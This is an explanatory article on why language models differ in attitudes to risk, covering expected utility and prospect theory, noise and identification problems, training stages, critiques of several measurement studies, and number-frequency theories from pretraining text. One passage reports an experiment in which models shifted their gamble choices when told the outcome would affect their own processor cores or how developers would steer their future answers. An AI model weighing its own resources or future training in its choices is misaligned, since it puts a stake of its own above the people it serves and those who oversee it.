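# Why language models differ in their attitudes to risk: pretraining data, model scale and fine-tuning as candidate origins

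## Risk preferences and the stages of training

In economics, an agent's risk preference is the way its choices trade expected payoff against uncertainty. Large language models now face such choices because people ask them for financial advice and build them into software that acts on its own. Researchers measure a model's risk preference much as they measure a person's, by offering it gambles and recording what it picks. The term refers only to those choices, not to any inner feeling. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) measured risk preferences across 50 models and found that they differ. Explaining the differences requires some theory of choice under risk and some knowledge of how developers train a model.

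### Choice under risk

Suppose a gamble pays either $50 or $150, with equal chances. Its expected value, the average payoff over many plays, is 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $150 = $100. An agent's certainty equivalent is the sure amount it finds as good as the gamble, and its risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral agent has a certainty equivalent of $100 and a risk premium of zero. A risk-averse agent would accept less than $100 in place of the gamble, while a risk-seeking agent would require more.

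Expected utility theory accounts for these attitudes with a utility function u, which gives the value an agent acts as if it places on each payoff. The agent weights the utility of each payoff by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the higher total U. If u is concave, each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, so falling from $100 to $50 reduces utility by more than rising from $100 to $150 increases it. If u(x) = ln x, an even gamble between $50 and $150 has an expected utility of ½ ln 50 + ½ ln 150, or ln √7,500. Its certainty equivalent is therefore √7,500, about $86.60, and the risk premium is $13.40.

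The logarithm belongs to a family of curves with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), which a single number ρ indexes:

u(x) = (x^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ) if ρ ≠ 1, and u(x) = ln x if ρ = 1

For the $50-or-$150 gamble, the family gives these values:

| ρ | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | $133.67 | −$33.67 | risk-seeking |
| 0 | $100.00 | $0 | risk-neutral |
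| 0.71 | $90.46 | $9.54 | slightly risk-averse |
| 1 | $86.60 | $13.40 | moderately risk-averse |
| 2 | $75.00 | $25.00 | more risk-averse |

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) uses the values −5, 0.71 and 1 as reference points for language models. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every payoff by some factor, such as ten, multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same factor.

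Human choices fit this scheme only in part. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 25 graduate students the same $50-or-$150 gamble, and the median certainty equivalent was $86, almost exactly the logarithmic answer. When the chance of $150 was only 5 percent, the median was $64, above the expected value of $55. Logarithmic utility gives $52.82 for that gamble, and no concave curve can give more than $55. The students were also risk-seeking when they faced an even chance of losing $50 or $150. They would accept a sure loss of at most about $92 to avoid that gamble, although its average loss was $100.

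Prospect theory, the descriptive model that Tversky and Kahneman developed for such findings, measures payoffs as gains and losses from a reference point and replaces probabilities with decision weights. Its value function and its weighting function are:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The exponent α sets how much the curve bends, λ is the extra weight on losses, and γ sets how far the weights depart from the true probabilities. The median estimates among the students were 0.88 for α, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 (gains) and 0.69 (losses) for γ. With γ at 0.61, a 5 percent chance of the larger prize gets a weight of about 13 percent and an even chance gets about 42 percent, which makes long shots more attractive and even chances less so than their true probabilities would.

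Under the theory, a gamble with two positive payoffs has the value v(low) + w(p) × [v(high) − v(low)]. With these numbers, the even chance of $50 or $150 in the original example is worth about $90.50. With the same curve but the true probability of one half, it would be worth about $98.40. On this account, most of the students' caution comes from the probability weights and very little from the curve. An experimenter who sees only that an agent turned down the gamble cannot tell whether the weights or the curve led to the refusal.

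Loss aversion appears in gambles that mix gains and losses. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible win was at least $202. Later work has slightly lowered the estimate of λ, the loss-aversion coefficient. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102.

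Together, the two functions predict a fourfold pattern: risk aversion for likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses. Tversky and Kahneman found the whole pattern in 22 of their 25 students. They also found almost no correlation between a student's attitudes to likely gains and to unlikely losses, and concluded that the students had no general trait of risk aversion. A single label such as "risk-averse" is therefore unreliable for a person, and there is little reason to expect it to be more reliable for a language model.

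### Preference and consistency

An agent may also choose differently when it meets the same question twice. The usual way to allow for this is the logit choice rule:

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(risky) − U(safe))))

Here β is choice consistency, meaning how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach certainty.

For an agent with logarithmic utility, the $50-or-$150 gamble is worth $86.60, so a sure $90 is slightly better. Offered the choice, the agent still takes the gamble 49 percent of the time when β = 1, 40 percent when β = 10 and 2 percent when β = 100, even though its utility curve is the same in all three cases. Anyone who only counted risky choices would report one cautious agent and two that seem close to indifferent.

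Estimating preference and consistency together has another problem. Apesteguia and Ballester show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that in standard models of this type, the chance of a risky choice does not always fall as risk aversion rises. In the running example, if β stays at 100 and ρ rises from 1 to 3, the agent becomes more risk-averse and should like the gamble less, yet its predicted chance of gambling rises from 2 percent to almost 50 percent. This happens because the CRRA formula brings the utilities of large payoffs closer together as ρ rises. The options then have nearly equal utility, so the rule predicts a nearly even choice, as if the agent were indifferent. A fitted estimate of risk aversion can therefore be misleading even when it is calculated correctly.

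### How developers train a model

Current language models are trained in several stages. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) lists next-word prediction, instruction fine-tuning, alignment with human preferences and mathematical reasoning, and calls the mixture a "soup of training methods".

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, including web pages, books and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to whichever token comes next, by minimising the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). That sum is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If the text contains many people choosing between a sure $100 and the $50-or-$150 gamble, and seven in ten take the sure $100, the best prediction gives that choice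 a probability of 70 percent. The payoffs themselves do not enter this calculation. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

Training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers. The loss is still the negative log-probability of the text, now counted over the answer, so the main change is in the data. SFT uses a far smaller collection of requests, each paired with the kind of reply the developer wants. If those replies tend to urge prudence about money, the model learns to do the same, whether or not anyone chose the examples for that reason.

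Preference optimisation uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgements, and then train the language model to write answers that earn a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and minimises this loss:

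−log σ(τ[log(p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻))])

In this formula y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, p the probability under the model in training, p_ref the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and τ a positive constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the same S-shaped curve as in the logit choice rule, here applied to answers. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A cautious judge could favor careful answers and so pass that caution on to the model through this loss.

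Reasoning training teaches a model to work through problems step by step, often by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. A program can check a calculation of a gamble's expected value, but not a preference between gambles. A model that has practised many such calculations may also make them when asked which gamble it prefers.

Developers do not all use the same sequence of training stages. In Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, each variant goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The developers publish checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each stage. But Ge and colleagues point out that the 7-billion-parameter conversational model begins its SFT from a checkpoint of its reasoning counterpart. Two finished models can therefore share part of their post-training as well as their pretraining.

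None of these objectives includes a term for how much risk the model should take, and Ge and colleagues remark that developers do not explicitly design language models to maximise expected payoff. Reinforcement learning does normally maximise expected reward, but this need not make a model risk neutral, because the reward is a score for the answer rather than a payoff from the gamble. A model that always recommends the safe option can earn a perfect score if the judges like that advice.

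Developers usually leave risk out of the training objective, but there are exceptions. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes RA-RLHF, which replaces average reward with performance in the worst-scoring cases to make rare harmful outputs rarer. Training a model to avoid bad scores need not make it cautious about money. Many developers also keep their post-training data private, so it is hard to rule out that some have deliberately trained models on gambles.

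### What it means to call a stage the origin

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) examines whether a model turns its own assessment of a risk into a decision in the same way across tasks such as steering a drone and investing money. It concludes that some models do, and refers to "stable risk personalities they have already acquired". Even if that is right, stability alone does not show where a model acquired its attitude to risk.

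One meaning of "origin" is the stage of training at which a behaviour first appears. Researchers can easily look for that stage by comparing checkpoints, but they can easily misidentify it because a base model may answer a question about gambles with another question, or with nothing usable, until SFT teaches it to reply "A" or "B". A preference that becomes visible after SFT could already have been present in the base model's probabilities.

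In a more demanding, causal sense, a stage is an origin of a risk preference if changing that stage's data or objective, with everything else held fixed, changes the model's choices. This is the better test, though its result may depend on the other stages. Fine-tuning on cautious answers might have a large effect on a base model that already leans towards caution and almost none on one that does not. In that case, neither stage accounts for a fixed share of the behaviour, just as a rectangle's width does not account for a fixed share of its area.

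The answer also depends on whether we are explaining a tendency that models share or a difference between them. Suppose one model values the $50-or-$150 gamble at $98 and another at $86. Both are risk-averse, and text that both developers used in pretraining could be the reason. That text cannot by itself explain the $12 gap, which requires some difference in the rest of the pretraining data, the size of the models, their post-training, or how they respond to the wording of the question. Conversely, a fine-tuning step that only the second model went through might explain the whole gap without explaining why both models value the gamble below its expected value.

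Existing measurements show both similarities and differences between models. Wang and colleagues gave six open models a 13-item questionnaire about financial risk tolerance, and all six scored as "average". When the same models chose between lotteries, their best-fitting utility functions came from different families and predicted between 60 and 94 percent of held-out choices, depending on the model. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices seven leading commercial and open models made between explicitly described gambles. The exponent of the value function was between 0.79 and 0.93 for all seven, close to the 0.87 they found for human participants. Choice consistency for gains ranged from 27 to 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed.

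Those numbers suggest that the models share a mild curve and differ mainly in how reliably they follow it, but the data are too limited to rely on that interpretation. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the human exponent dropped from 0.87 to 0.04 under a different but equally standard version of the formula.

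## How much models differ, and how much of it is measurement

*AI as Decision-Maker*, by Shumiao Ouyang, Hayong Yun and Xingjian Zheng, is a survey of 50 models. For its December 2025 version, the researchers used five tasks designed to elicit attitudes to risk and repeated every question 100 times. The models ranged from one with 360 million parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers concluded that each model has a "remarkably stable 'risk persona'". Whether they are right matters because there is little point in tracing a trait to pretraining or fine-tuning if it disappears when the question changes.

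### The tasks and the range of answers

In the direct question, a model picks the label that best describes it: risk-loving (the survey's word for risk-seeking), risk-neutral or risk-averse. In the questionnaire, it rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The other three tasks involve payoffs. The Gneezy-Potters task, which two economists designed for human subjects, gives the model $10 and asks how much to bet. The Eckel-Grossman task offers six 50/50 gambles, from A, which pays 28 either way, to F, which pays 2 or 70. In the real-investment task, the model splits $100 between a stock-market fund and a Treasury bond, again answering on a scale from 0 to 10.

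| Task | Risk-neutral answer | Lowest model average | Highest model average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire (0 to 10) | none | 0.00 (Baichuan2-7B-Chat) | 8.11 (Zephyr-7B-Beta) | 5.86 |
| Gneezy-Potters ($0 to $10) | 10 | 0.00 (two Gemma models) | 9.56 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3.39 |
| Eckel-Grossman (A = 1 to F = 6) | 5 or 6 | 1.00 (ChatGLM-6B) | 6.00 (three models) | 2.73 |
| Real investment (0 to 10) | 10 | 1.93 (a Llama 3 variant) | 9.00 (Sea-Lion-7B) | 6.71 |

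The Gneezy-Potters bet has a 67 percent chance of losing the stake and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar bet therefore has an expected gain of 0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1 = $0.155, so a risk-neutral agent would bet all $10. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within a dollar of that. An earlier version of the survey, reported in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), offered 30 models an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. That bet has an expected gain of zero, so a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent to how much it bet, and the average bets in the two versions are not comparable.

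To test stability, the researchers multiplied the stakes in the three payoff tasks by 10 and by 100, ranked the models from most cautious to boldest at each level, and compared the rankings. They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in one ranking that a linear fit to the other explains. For real investment, R² was 0.73 at 10 times the stakes and 0.95 at 100 times. The corresponding values were 0.46 and 0.51 for Gneezy-Potters, and 0.64 and 0.45 for Eckel-Grossman.

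The high stability figures for real investment are easy to overrate. Models answer with a score from 0 to 10 whatever the endowment, so a model that ignored the endowment would look perfectly stable. The ranking of models would also stay the same if they all became more cautious by the same amount.

That second possibility is close to what later models do. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models gambles with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times the expected value. At an expected value of $100, this is the $50-or-$150 gamble of the previous section. They raised the expected value in steps from $10 to $10 million, compared each gamble with 41 sure amounts and asked every question 50 times. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but its risk premium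 reached about 8 percent of the expected value at $10 million. The premium rose from about 5 to 15 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

The order of the models hardly changed over this range, although four of the six became clearly more cautious. Under constant relative risk aversion, a model's percentage would be the same at every scale, so no single value of ρ describes any of those four.

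### Agreement between tasks

If models have general risk personas, a model that is bold in one task should also be bold in the others. The survey tests this by regressing the results of four tasks on the labels models chose in the direct question. For each task, the regressions compare both "risk-loving" and "risk-averse" with "risk-neutral", which gives eight comparisons. On the questionnaire, for example, a model that always answered "risk-loving" scored about 3.6 points higher than one that always answered "risk-neutral". Five of the comparisons are statistically significant, one of them only at the loose 10 percent level. The researchers take this as proof that self-reports reliably match behaviour.

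None of those regressions compares the payoff tasks with one another, but the survey's published averages allow it. Across the 50 models, the average Gneezy-Potters bet and the average Eckel-Grossman score have a correlation of about −0.06, so how much a model bets in the first test is almost no help in predicting which gamble it picks in the second. The correlation with real investment is about 0.22 for Eckel-Grossman and about 0.31 for Gneezy-Potters. With 50 models, anything below roughly 0.28 is hard to tell from zero.

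GPT-4o's answers imply different attitudes to risk in different tasks. If it has a CRRA utility function and counts only the money in the question, its bet of $3.39 implies a ρ of about 0.2. An agent with that ρ should pick option E in the Eckel-Grossman task, for a score of 5, even with the probability weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people. GPT-4o averaged 2.73, between options B and C, which suit agents with a ρ above about 0.7. On the direct question, 99 percent of its valid answers were "risk-neutral".

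Other models are even harder to label. Zephyr-7B-Beta had the highest questionnaire score but described itself as risk-averse 99 percent of the time. Baichuan2-7B-Chat rated its willingness to take risks at zero in every run, then bet an average of $5.90 of its $10. ChatGLM-6B always chose the safest Eckel-Grossman option but put 74 percent of its investment into stocks.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reviews two earlier experiments that also found self-reports to be a poor guide to behaviour. In one, prompts that assigned the model a persona changed its self-reported self-regulation but not its risk-taking in the Columbia Card Task, a game in which players turn over cards for points until they stop or hit a losing card. In the other, even questionnaires written for a specific task agreed only weakly with behaviour in the same session,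 and the agreement disappeared when the session changed. The paper notes that people show this gap too. In a large study, their results on behavioural risk tasks correlated weakly with one another and with questionnaires. Weak correlations may therefore reflect poor tests as much as the absence of a preference.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used a different kind of self-report, asking models to rate how good or bad various wins and losses would feel on a scale from −50 to +50. When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, even small sums often got near-maximal ratings, and the exponents of the fitted curves ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. When two of the models rated many amounts in one prompt, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, making the curves almost straight. For these two models, the ratings from separate prompts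 did not reliably predict choices between gambles any better than the money amounts did.

Measured preferences can also depend on the task when they are unrelated to risk and inferred from choices rather than self-reports. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in standard elicitation tasks than in strategic games.

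By contrast, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* found that repeated trials of the same task formed tight clusters for most models, with similar assessments of a risk leading to similar decisions. The main exception was Grok 4, whose decisions were scattered in two of the three tasks. But repeating a task is an easier test of consistency than changing it, and the survey's models also tend to be consistent when a task is repeated.

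### Noise that looks like a preference

Low choice consistency can pass for caution or for boldness. Suppose a risk-neutral agent chooses between $50 for sure and some chance of $100, and follows the logit rule with utility measured in dollars. It then takes the gamble this often:

| Chance of $100 | Expected value | β = 0.2 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60 | 88% | 55% |
| 40% | $40 | 12% | 45% |

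Both columns describe the same preference, but the noisy agent looks more cautious than the consistent one on the 60 percent menu and bolder on the 40 percent menu.

An experimenter who saw only the first menu and assumed β = 0.2 for both agents would mistakenly conclude that the noisy one values the gamble at $51, with a risk premium of $9. From the second menu alone, the experimenter would conclude that the same agent values a gamble worth $40 at $49, so it would seem risk-seeking by the same $9. Anyone who used both menus would notice that the agent's choices barely respond to the odds.

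Each payoff task in the survey has only one menu at each level of stakes. Answering the Eckel-Grossman question by rolling a fair die would give an average score of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.71. Baichuan2-7B-Chat's results were similar, with an average of 3.75 and a standard deviation of 1.78, so random choice could explain its apparently moderate taste for risk.

The amount of noise also depends on the sampling temperature, which the experimenter controls. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, divides the scores by the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that for one-token answers this procedure is mathematically identical to the logit choice rule. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling β. A model that takes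 the gamble 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 will take it 98 percent of the time at 0.5 and 73 percent of the time at 2.

The survey ran open models at their default temperatures, typically between 0.3 and 0.7, so two models with identical scores for the options could have given different mixes of answers. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the randomness but also hide whether a choice was close.

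### When choices are too consistent

Very consistent choices cause a different problem, because many combinations of parameters then fit the data equally well. Economists call this a failure of identification. If a model takes the gamble in every run when the chance of $100 is 60 percent and in none when it is 40 percent, the fit keeps improving as β grows. The estimate then ends up at the maximum the software allows, as it did in the experiment by Ge and colleagues.

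The risk preference itself is just as uncertain. With CRRA utility, any ρ between about −0.32 and 0.26 produces exactly those choices. Within that range, some agents would bet all $10 in the Gneezy-Potters task and others only about $2.60.

More closely spaced sure amounts narrow the range of ρ that fits a model's choices. In their stability tests, Mikaelson and colleagues offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. Several recent models gambled at 9 and took the sure amount at 10, which gives a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 and counts as risk neutral. Any ρ from 0 to 0.13 fits that pattern, but as ρ rises over this range, the Gneezy-Potters bet still falls from $10 to about $5.20. Some of the disagreement between tasks could therefore arise because the tests are sensitive to different degrees of risk aversion.

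*Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines risk preference as the degree to which someone prefers a certain outcome to a risky one with the same expected reward, and many experiments offer this choice. Their results need careful interpretation, because even a tiny leaning towards safety is enough to make a nearly deterministic model choose the sure option almost every time.

Five of the nine models Marks and Vollberg tested took the gamble in at least 94 percent of trials when it had the higher expected value and in at most 10 percent when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most models took it in only 11 to 38 percent of trials. A study that tested only ties would have found strong risk aversion in models that otherwise almost always follow expected value. GPT-4o mini took the gamble about half the time throughout, including 54 percent of trials when it had the lower expected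 value and 57 percent when the two were equal.

Loss aversion (λ) and choice consistency (β) cannot be estimated separately from gambles with only losses. Both scale the difference between the options, so choices depend only on their product, and an agent with λ = 2 and β = 0.1 behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and β = 0.2. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated one consistency value for gains and another for losses, and used the ratio of the two as a rough stand-in for loss aversion.

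Buchanan and Foster avoid some of these difficulties through the design of their experiment. Their twelve models choose between two portfolios with stated expected returns and standard deviations, and must answer with a single token. The researchers give each portfolio the value V = μ − bR, where μ is the expected return, R = σ² + μ² is the average squared return, and b is the strength of risk aversion. Take a portfolio that returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another that returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. With returns written as decimals, an agent prefers the second if b is below about 1.67. The log-odds of choosing one portfolio over the other are

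(κ/τ) × (Δμ − bΔR)

Here τ is the temperature, κ converts value into the model's internal scores, and Δ is the difference between the portfolios. With enough menus, a regression can estimate one coefficient for Δμ and another for ΔR. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign cancels κ/τ and leaves b. Because V falls linearly as b rises, greater risk aversion always makes the model less likely to choose the riskier portfolio, so the reversal that Apesteguia and Ballester described cannot occur. The estimate of b is still unreliable for a model whose choices barely respond to expected return, because the divisor is then close to zero.

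### Order, wording and missing answers

Many language models favour an option because of its place in the list. Suppose a model adds 1 to the logit of whichever option comes first. The consistent agent in the earlier example, which takes the 60 percent gamble 88 percent of the time, would then take it 95 percent of the time when the gamble is listed first and 73 percent when it is listed second. Asking every question in both orders reveals the bias, and averaging the two logits removes it.

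The survey reports shuffling the options only for the direct question. Its printed Eckel-Grossman prompt lists the gambles from safest to riskiest, so a model that habitually chose the last letter would appear to be risk-seeking. Gemma-7B picked F, the last option, in all 100 runs, although it usually called itself risk-averse and bet only $3.16 in the Gneezy-Potters task.

Order still matters for some recent models. Using the 20-token gamble, Mikaelson and colleagues found that reversing the options moved the certainty equivalent of Claude Opus 5 by 0.95 tokens. Showing all eleven sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, no change of order, presentation, response format or phrasing had an effect of more than 0.19. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the figures measure spread, so they show the opposite.)

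Rewording a prompt has less effect when the prompt makes the stakes clear. The same researchers tested realistic scenarios in which models tend to be cautious. Where a bad result meant a lower number, such as less revenue, rewording shifted the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalised scale. Where a bad result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, the shift was at most 0.06. The models were equally far from risk neutrality in both kinds of scenario, so stable answers are not necessarily risk-neutral.

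The language of the prompt can also matter, at least when a model imitates other people. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini predict the lottery choices of survey participants in four cities. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the models' predictions were less accurate with Chinese prompts than with English ones.

Nearly all the survey's prompts require a bare answer, such as a number or a letter, because the researchers feared that asking for step-by-step reasoning might alter the models' preferences. Mikaelson and colleagues did find that older OpenAI models made choices closer to risk neutrality when they explained their thinking first. Neither format is a better measure of a model's true preference. The more informative format is the one that matches how the model will be used, such as bare answers for quick choices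 inside a piece of software or reasoned answers for an analysis written for a client.

The survey also compares unlike conditions here, since OpenAI's o1 models reason before they reply even when the prompt asks only for a number. In the Gneezy-Potters task, o1-preview bet $4.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.85. That is close to the maximum possible for that average, so the model must have bet everything in some runs and nothing in most of the others. One possible explanation is that the prompt is ambiguous. If "win two and a half times the amount you bet" includes the return of the stake, the net gain is only $1.50 per dollar, and each dollar bet has an expected loss of $0.175. A risk-neutral agent would then bet nothing, whereas it would bet the full $10 if the winnings came on top of the stake. This explanation is a guess from an average and a spread, but if it is right, the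 apparent taste for risk depends on how the model interpreted one sentence.

When a model declined to name a bet, the survey filled the gap with that model's average answer. This leaves the average unchanged but hides the refusals and reduces the standard deviation, by about a tenth if 20 replies in 100 are refusals. The researchers say that models rarely refused. Yet in the Eckel-Grossman task they report an average of 5.42 and a standard deviation of 0.22 for Baichuan-13B-Chat, and whole-number scores with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.49. The reported figure could be a simple error, or it could result from filled-in averages if they replaced about four fifths of the replies. Rather than fill in refusals, Mikaelson and colleagues count the very high refusal rate of Claude Opus 5.5 as extreme risk aversion.

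Some other entries in the survey need checking before anyone relies on them. Yi-6B-Chat's bets have a reported standard deviation of 6.46, but the maximum possible for bets between $0 and $10 is about 5. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B have identical averages and standard deviations in three tasks. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's self-descriptions are mostly risk-neutral in the main table, but in the table for the survey's fine-tuning experiment, 54 are risk-loving and none are risk-neutral.

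### Hypothetical stakes

No model in the survey could win or lose anything. People tend to become more cautious when the money is real, but it is unclear what would count as a real payoff for a language model. Mikaelson and colleagues tried several possible payoffs, telling nine models that the final number of tokens would decide how many extra processor cores the model or another AI system received, or how strongly developers would steer its future answers towards helpfulness. If the tokens went to a person, each was worth $10.

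Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences. Of the 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change after a correction for multiple tests, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. Qwen3-8B showed the largest raw shift, more than 4 tokens, but its choices did not follow the sure amounts in an orderly way, so the researchers could not calculate a certainty equivalent. The consequences were only sentences in a prompt, and the researchers do not claim that the models took them to be real, but the experiment shows that a few words about consequences can change a model's measured risk preference.

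### The differences that survive

Better-controlled experiments still find differences between models. After accounting for position bias, Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse, but that their degrees of risk aversion differed enough that they would choose different portfolios from the same menu. The models also ranked portfolios mostly consistently. Adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but this affects the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent between them.

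The gaps in the token experiment are equally clear. When Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose for a person, with no consequence attached, the certainty equivalent was 7.98 tokens for Claude Opus 5 (95 percent interval 7.86 to 8.11) and 9.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol (9.02 to 9.98). Sampling noise cannot explain this gap, which is also larger than the effect of any single change of format or order on Opus 5's result.

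However, the gap depends on the task. When the same two models chose for themselves, their certainty equivalents were 9.10 and 9.50, with overlapping intervals. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person, so it would rank among the least cautious models in the first case and as the most cautious in the second. An explanation of why models differ therefore can't assume a single ranking from most to least cautious.

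Models differ in how sensitive they are to the details of a gamble at least as much as they differ in average caution. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same certainty equivalent regardless of who received the tokens or what the tokens could buy, but it became more cautious as the stakes rose towards $10 million. Its insensitivity to the recipient and its sensitivity to the stakes may well have different origins in its training.

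## What pretraining text could teach a model about risk

Pretraining text contains many prices, salaries and percentages, as well as people's opinions about taking chances. A model could acquire an attitude to risk from either. The frequency of different numbers could affect how well the model tells one amount from another, even if the text never discussed gambles. The opinions could teach it which choices people usually make and recommend. The evidence for both ideas is mostly indirect. Experiments in which researchers added or removed pretraining documents provide better causal evidence, but they dealt mainly with other kinds of behaviour.

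### Sums of money as ranks

The idea that number frequencies could make an agent cautious comes from psychology. In *Decision by sampling*, Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006) proposed that people judge a sum of money by recalling a sample of other sums and counting how many are smaller, rather than by using an internal scale of value. If the sum has rank R among N sums, counting from the smallest, its subjective value is (R − 1)/(N − 1), which runs from 0 to 1.

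Suppose someone remembers these seven sums:

| Sum | $10 | $20 | $50 | $100 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Value | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |

Going from $100 to $200 gains one rank, and so does going from $500 to $1,000, although that step is five times as large in dollars. The curve is therefore concave, which makes an agent who uses it risk-averse. An even chance of $100 or $1,000 has an average value of 0.75, halfway between the values of $200 and $500. Interpolating between those two sums gives a certainty equivalent of about $350, far below the expected value of $550. The risk aversion arises entirely because small sums are more common in memory than large ones. With evenly spaced memories ($100, $200, $300 and so on), the curve would be straight and the agent risk-neutral.

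Stewart and his colleagues estimated how often people encounter different sums of money from a year's sample of payments into and out of accounts at a British bank. The frequency of an amount x roughly followed a power law, x^−0.93 for credits and x^−0.96 for debits. Summing the credit frequencies to get ranks gives a value curve for gains of about x^0.07. On that curve, £1,000 is worth only 5 percent more than £500, and the $50-or-$150 gamble has a certainty equivalent of about $87.50, close to the $86 of Tversky and Kahneman's median student. The data also predict some loss aversion. People tend to receive money in a few large sums and spend it in many small ones, so a loss ranks higher among losses than an equal gain does among gains.

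The researchers used text to study probabilities, so this part of their work is the most relevant to language models. They took 71 English phrases for probabilities, asked 40 people what number each phrase suggested, and counted the phrases in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words. After they corrected for unrelated uses, "never" appeared about 38,600 times and "likely" about 14,200 times, but "fifty-fifty chance" only 9 times. Writers mostly describe things as close to impossible or close to certain, so ranks change quickly at the two ends and slowly in the middle. When the researchers fitted Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function to these ranks, they got a γ of 0.59, compared with 0.61 from the students' choices for gains.

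The theory predicts the direction of people's caution better than its size. The match is weaker when the money curve and the probability weights are combined, because the certainty equivalent of the $50-or-$150 gamble then falls to about $79, which is lower than the median student's.

Psychologists also disagree about whether people value sums by rank. Ungemach et al. (2011), in *How Incidental Values From the Environment*, reported that prices people had just seen affected their choices, as the theory predicts. In one experiment, people chose between a 55 percent chance of £0.50 and a 15 percent chance of £1.50. Some had just seen prices between the two prizes, while others had seen one price below both and one above both. Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin (2025), in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, object that this changed the range of recent prices as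 well as the prizes' ranks among them, so rank may not have caused the effect.

Forsgren and his co-authors ran their own test on 728 people. Participants first made choices involving mostly low or mostly high sums, and then all faced the same gambles. The researchers found strong evidence against the prediction that the earlier sums would affect the later choices. They also found that people valued identical gambles differently when the gambles appeared as job offers.

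That result is evidence against the theory as an account of how recent experience affects people. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a lifetime's exposure to numbers, and weaker still about pretraining. Number frequencies could affect a language model even if it doesn't compare an amount with a remembered sample, because it might learn to distinguish common amounts more finely than rare ones.

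### A model that saw only arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested whether a model can treat gambles as people do without training on natural language. They built Arithmetic-GPT, a language model with about 10 million parameters, and pretrained it on a million equations of the kind used to calculate expected value, such as 0.5\*100=+50 and 30\*0.79−261\*0.83=−192.93. The training data contained no English sentences or human choices.

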